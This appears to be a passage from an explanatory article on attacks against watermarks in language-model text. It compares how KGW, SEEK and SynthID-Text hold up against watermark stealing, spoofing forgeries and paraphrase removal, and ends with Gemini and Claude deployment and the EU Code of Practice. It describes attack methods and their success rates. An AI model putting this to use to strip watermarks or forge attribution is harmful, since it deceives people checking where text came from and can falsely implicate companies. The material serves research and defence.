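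The attacker knows how the watermark works but has no key, no detector and no unwatermarked text from the same model. The attack needs a lot of output. In later tests, the same group collected 30,000 responses of about 800 tokens each, or 24 million tokens. That is 120 times the 200,000 that Rastogi and Pruthi needed for a fixed list, so the number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the watermark. If the $50 bought a similar amount, Rastogi and Pruthi's sample would have cost about 40 cents, and neither price would deter many people.

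An attacker who has learned which tokens are probably green can favour them to write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. This is called spoofing, and someone could use it to make a company's model appear to have written threats, for example. The attacker can also avoid those tokens to remove the watermark from the model's real output.

Earlier work had discussed stealing mainly as a way to spoof watermarks. Jovanović and colleagues showed that it also makes removing them much easier, as Rastogi and Pruthi found with fixed lists. On two earlier red-green watermarks, the stolen information raised DIPPER's removal success rate from 2% to 90% and from 26% to 85%.

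These texts averaged about 1,000 tokens, five times as long as Rastogi and Pruthi's, which makes removal harder. A removal also counted only if P-SP rated the result a good paraphrase. But the detector's false positive rate was 0.1% instead of 1%, which makes removal easier.

### Secrecy against robustness

KGW's designers faced a trade-off between hiding the watermark's lists and making the watermark survive edits. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off and proposed a watermark, SEEK, to avoid it.

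The table gives some of their results. The first column of figures is the percentage of watermarked texts detected after paraphrasing with DIPPER at the milder of two settings, at a 1% false positive rate. The second is the percentage of texts forged with Jovanović and colleagues' method that the detector accepted, at a 0.1% false positive rate. The two tests used different prompts.

| Watermark | Detected after paraphrasing | Forgeries accepted |
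|---|---|---|
| KGW, one token decides, window of 3 | 92.1 | 98 |
| KGW, one token decides, window of 4 | 82.6 | 85 |
| KGW, one token decides, window of 6 | 71.0 | 13 |
| KGW, all tokens decide, window of 4 | 29.5 | 17 |
| SEEK, window of 6 | 96.0 | 10 |

(These windows include the token being coloured, so the second row is SelfHash.)

The two KGW versions with a window of four show that window length is only part of the trade-off. If every token in the window affects the list, the attacker has to learn each combination separately and forgery succeeds much less often, but the watermark rarely survives paraphrasing.

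SEEK uses a longer window with some redundancy. It sorts tokens into six groups, and each group controls the colours of one-sixth of the vocabulary. Those colours depend only on whether the window contains at least one token from the group. If a paraphraser replaces that token, the window may still contain another from the same group, in which case the detector can rebuild the same list.

SEEK did better than KGW on both measures, but under the harsher DIPPER setting its detection rate still fell to between 37% and 53%, depending on the dataset. SelfHash did worse, at 11% to 26%.

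SEEK may also be easier to learn than the forgery results suggest. Each token's colour has only two possible settings, depending on whether its controlling group appears in the window. If tokens fall evenly into the six groups, a given group appears in a six-token window about 67% of the time (1 − (5/6)⁶). Some tokens would be green under both settings, so the watermark would always favour them and raise their overall frequency. Rastogi and Pruthi look for this kind of shift when they count tokens. This is an inference from SEEK's design, and Shen and colleagues' main removal tests don't check it because they used only paraphrasers that had learned nothing about the watermark.

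### SynthID-Text is hard to forge but easy to remove

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, is on the secret but fragile side of the trade-off. It uses tournament sampling instead of a green list. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a set of random-looking scores for each candidate. The candidates compete in pairs on these scores, and the software writes the final winner. Watermarked text therefore scores slightly higher than chance, and a detector with the key can measure the difference. As with KGW, simply counting how often each word appears should reveal very little about these scores.

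In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tested the published version of the watermark on Llama2-7B, a small open model, rather than on Gemini. They began with earlier red-green watermarks and added SynthID-Text's features one at a time. A forgery counted as a success if GPT-4 rated the text as high quality and the detector identified it as watermarked at a 0.1% false positive rate.

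| Watermark | Successful forgeries | Removed by ordinary DIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier red-green watermarks | above 80% | 2% and 26% |
| Longer context | 15% | above 90% |
| Longer context and tournament sampling | 9% | above 90% |
| SynthID-Text (also skips repeated contexts) | 4% | above 90% |

The longer context accounts for most of the change in both columns. Tournament sampling probably makes forgery harder still because the attack assumes a watermark boosts all green tokens equally. Skipping repeated contexts leaves less of the watermark in the sample for the attacker to learn from.

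The attacker can partly make up for this with more data. Tripling the number of queries to 90,000 raised successful forgeries from 4% to 15%. But a separate test could detect statistical traces of the forgery, given enough forged text. Jovanović and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for SynthID-Text, so a tailored attack might succeed more often.

An attacker hardly needs to learn anything about SynthID-Text to remove it. DIPPER's success rate was already above 90% without stealing, which raised it to nearly 100%. Google DeepMind had also seen signs of this weakness in its own tests, where paraphrasing lowered the AUC for telling watermarked texts of 1,000 tokens from unwatermarked ones to 0.7. By contrast, mild paraphrasing did little to Unigram until DIPPER had the green list.

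### Is stealing worth the trouble?

If ordinary rewriting removes most watermarks, an attacker gains little by first learning which tokens they favor. *MarkSec*, published in September 2026, provides the broadest comparison. It covers six watermarks and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with 100 prompts from each of three datasets. An automatic judge, Prometheus, scored the quality of each rewrite. The main measure counted a removal only if the detector flagged the original text but not the rewrite, and Prometheus gave the rewrite at least 3 out of 5.

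Having a general language model rewrite the whole text was the most effective method on this measure. On web-page prompts, it had the highest average success against every watermark. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Watermark | Detected before rewriting | Removed, of those detected | Removed with acceptable quality, of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 96% | 79% | 69% |
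| Unigram | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| SIR | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| Unbiased Watermark | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| DIP | 79% | 94% | 70% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

(Unbiased Watermark and DIP are designed to keep the model's overall distribution of tokens unchanged.)

Among the texts that the detector initially caught, rewriting removed 81% of the SIR watermarks, slightly more than for KGW. The last column doesn't show that SIR is the most robust, because the detector missed more than a quarter of SIR's texts before anyone rewrote them, and those texts can't count as removals.

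An attack can also seem effective only because it damages the text. On two of the models, one editing attack removed SynthID-Text from 186 of 191 detected texts, but only 49 of the results passed the quality test. General rewriting removed the watermark from 178 of 192 detected texts, and 170 of the results passed.

*MarkSec* also tested five methods that learn about the watermark before rewriting the text, but only on KGW, with one model and four settings. The best, B4, learns to imitate the watermarked model's output and uses that imitation to guide its rewriting. It beat the best general method by 13 percentage points in one setting and 3 in another, and did worse by 3 and 2 points in the other two. With about 100 texts per method, a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, so only the 13-point lead means much. The other four methods did worse than general rewriting in every setting.

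This is good evidence against the idea that stealing always helps. It is weaker evidence about Rastogi and Pruthi's result, because *MarkSec* did not test their method or try any of the five on Unigram or SIR, which are easier to learn. The comparison suggests that someone with a good general model would often not bother to steal the watermark.

*MarkSec* also disagrees sharply with Jovanović and colleagues on spoofing. In *MarkSec*'s tests, their method got only 0% to 1% of its forgeries past the KGW detector. In Shen and colleagues' tests, which used 30,000 responses, the same method succeeded with 83% to 98% of forgeries on short-window versions of KGW. The difference may be due to a smaller sample, since *MarkSec* gave each method its own budget for learning the watermark, or to some other detail of the set-up. KGW is still clearly open to forgery. Another method, DE-MARK, got 98% to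 100% of its forgeries accepted, and 47% to 64% also passed the quality test.

### Evidence that watermarks last longer

Some studies report much lower removal rates. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, tried nine kinds of rewriting, including translation, paraphrasing and synonym replacement, on texts from 100 prompts. None of the nine methods succeeded more than 14% of the time against SynthID-Text or more than 23% against Unigram.

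The difference comes largely from how Rastogi and Pruthi define success. An attack on SynthID-Text succeeded only if the resulting text scored below 0.5. Unwatermarked text averaged 0.501 in the same experiment, so about half of it would fail this test, and even an attack that removed the watermark completely would succeed only about half the time.

A real detector would use a higher threshold. The unwatermarked scores had a standard deviation of 0.009, so a 1% false positive rate would require a threshold of about 0.501 + 2.33 × 0.009, or 0.522. Watermarked text averaged 0.563, but four of the nine kinds of rewriting brought the average below 0.522, so a typical text rewritten in one of those ways would have escaped detection. All four also more than doubled the number of grammatical errors, which supports Ng and colleagues' broader point that removing a watermark usually lowers quality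 somewhat.

The Unigram figure has the same problem. The watermark counted as removed only if the z-score fell below zero, but the most effective paraphraser brought the average down to 0.93, well under the 2.33 needed to detect the watermark at a 1% false positive rate.

*Sandcastles in the Storm*, a paper from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tests the theoretical claim that a long series of small random edits can erase any watermark without reducing quality. It finds that texts still carry traces of their origin after hundreds of edits, which is a good reason to doubt that such edits inevitably remove the watermark. But a text can carry these traces and still score too low for the watermark detector to flag it. Small random edits are also a different attack from rewriting whole passages, especially when the rewriting avoids known green tokens.

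### Gemini, Claude and the EU rules

SynthID-Text is now in wide use. According to Search Engine Journal, Google says it watermarks text from the Gemini app and website. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company did so to comply with the EU AI Act, and that it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. By early December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models.

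Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can leave no detectable mark. Very short passages may not carry a reliable signal. These statements fit the tests on open models, but those tests can't give a removal rate for Claude or Gemini, because the companies' models are different and Anthropic may have changed parts of the method.

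Jonas Geiping, who helped design KGW, gives a similar but more cautious account. According to Search Engine Journal, he thinks that paraphrasing can remove a watermark but won't always do so, and that removing one from a long document takes more than light paraphrasing.

Claude's watermark detector is also available only in private preview, to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that need to check their own output. This makes it harder for an attacker to test rewritten text, but doesn't stop them from learning the watermark's preferences, which requires no detector. It also means that most people who come across a suspicious text can't check it themselves.

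The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the official standard for robustness. The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's marking rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July.

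Companies that sign the part of the Code on marking must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the length of the texts in Rastogi and Pruthi's main test. The watermark and detector must keep working under typical processing and deliberate attacks, "to the extent technically feasible". Typical processing includes paraphrasing, word substitution and translation into another language and back, as well as cropping an image or compressing a file. Companies must also assess attacks that copy, remove or modify a watermark, but they choose which threats are plausible for their own systems.

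The Code sets no minimum detection rate after paraphrasing. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies use their own to test their watermarks, and may bring in outside experts to attack them. The Code accepts that text watermarks can be less reliable than other kinds, so it lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts for now. A watermark that many paraphrases remove could therefore still comply if the company can show that nothing much better is technically feasible.
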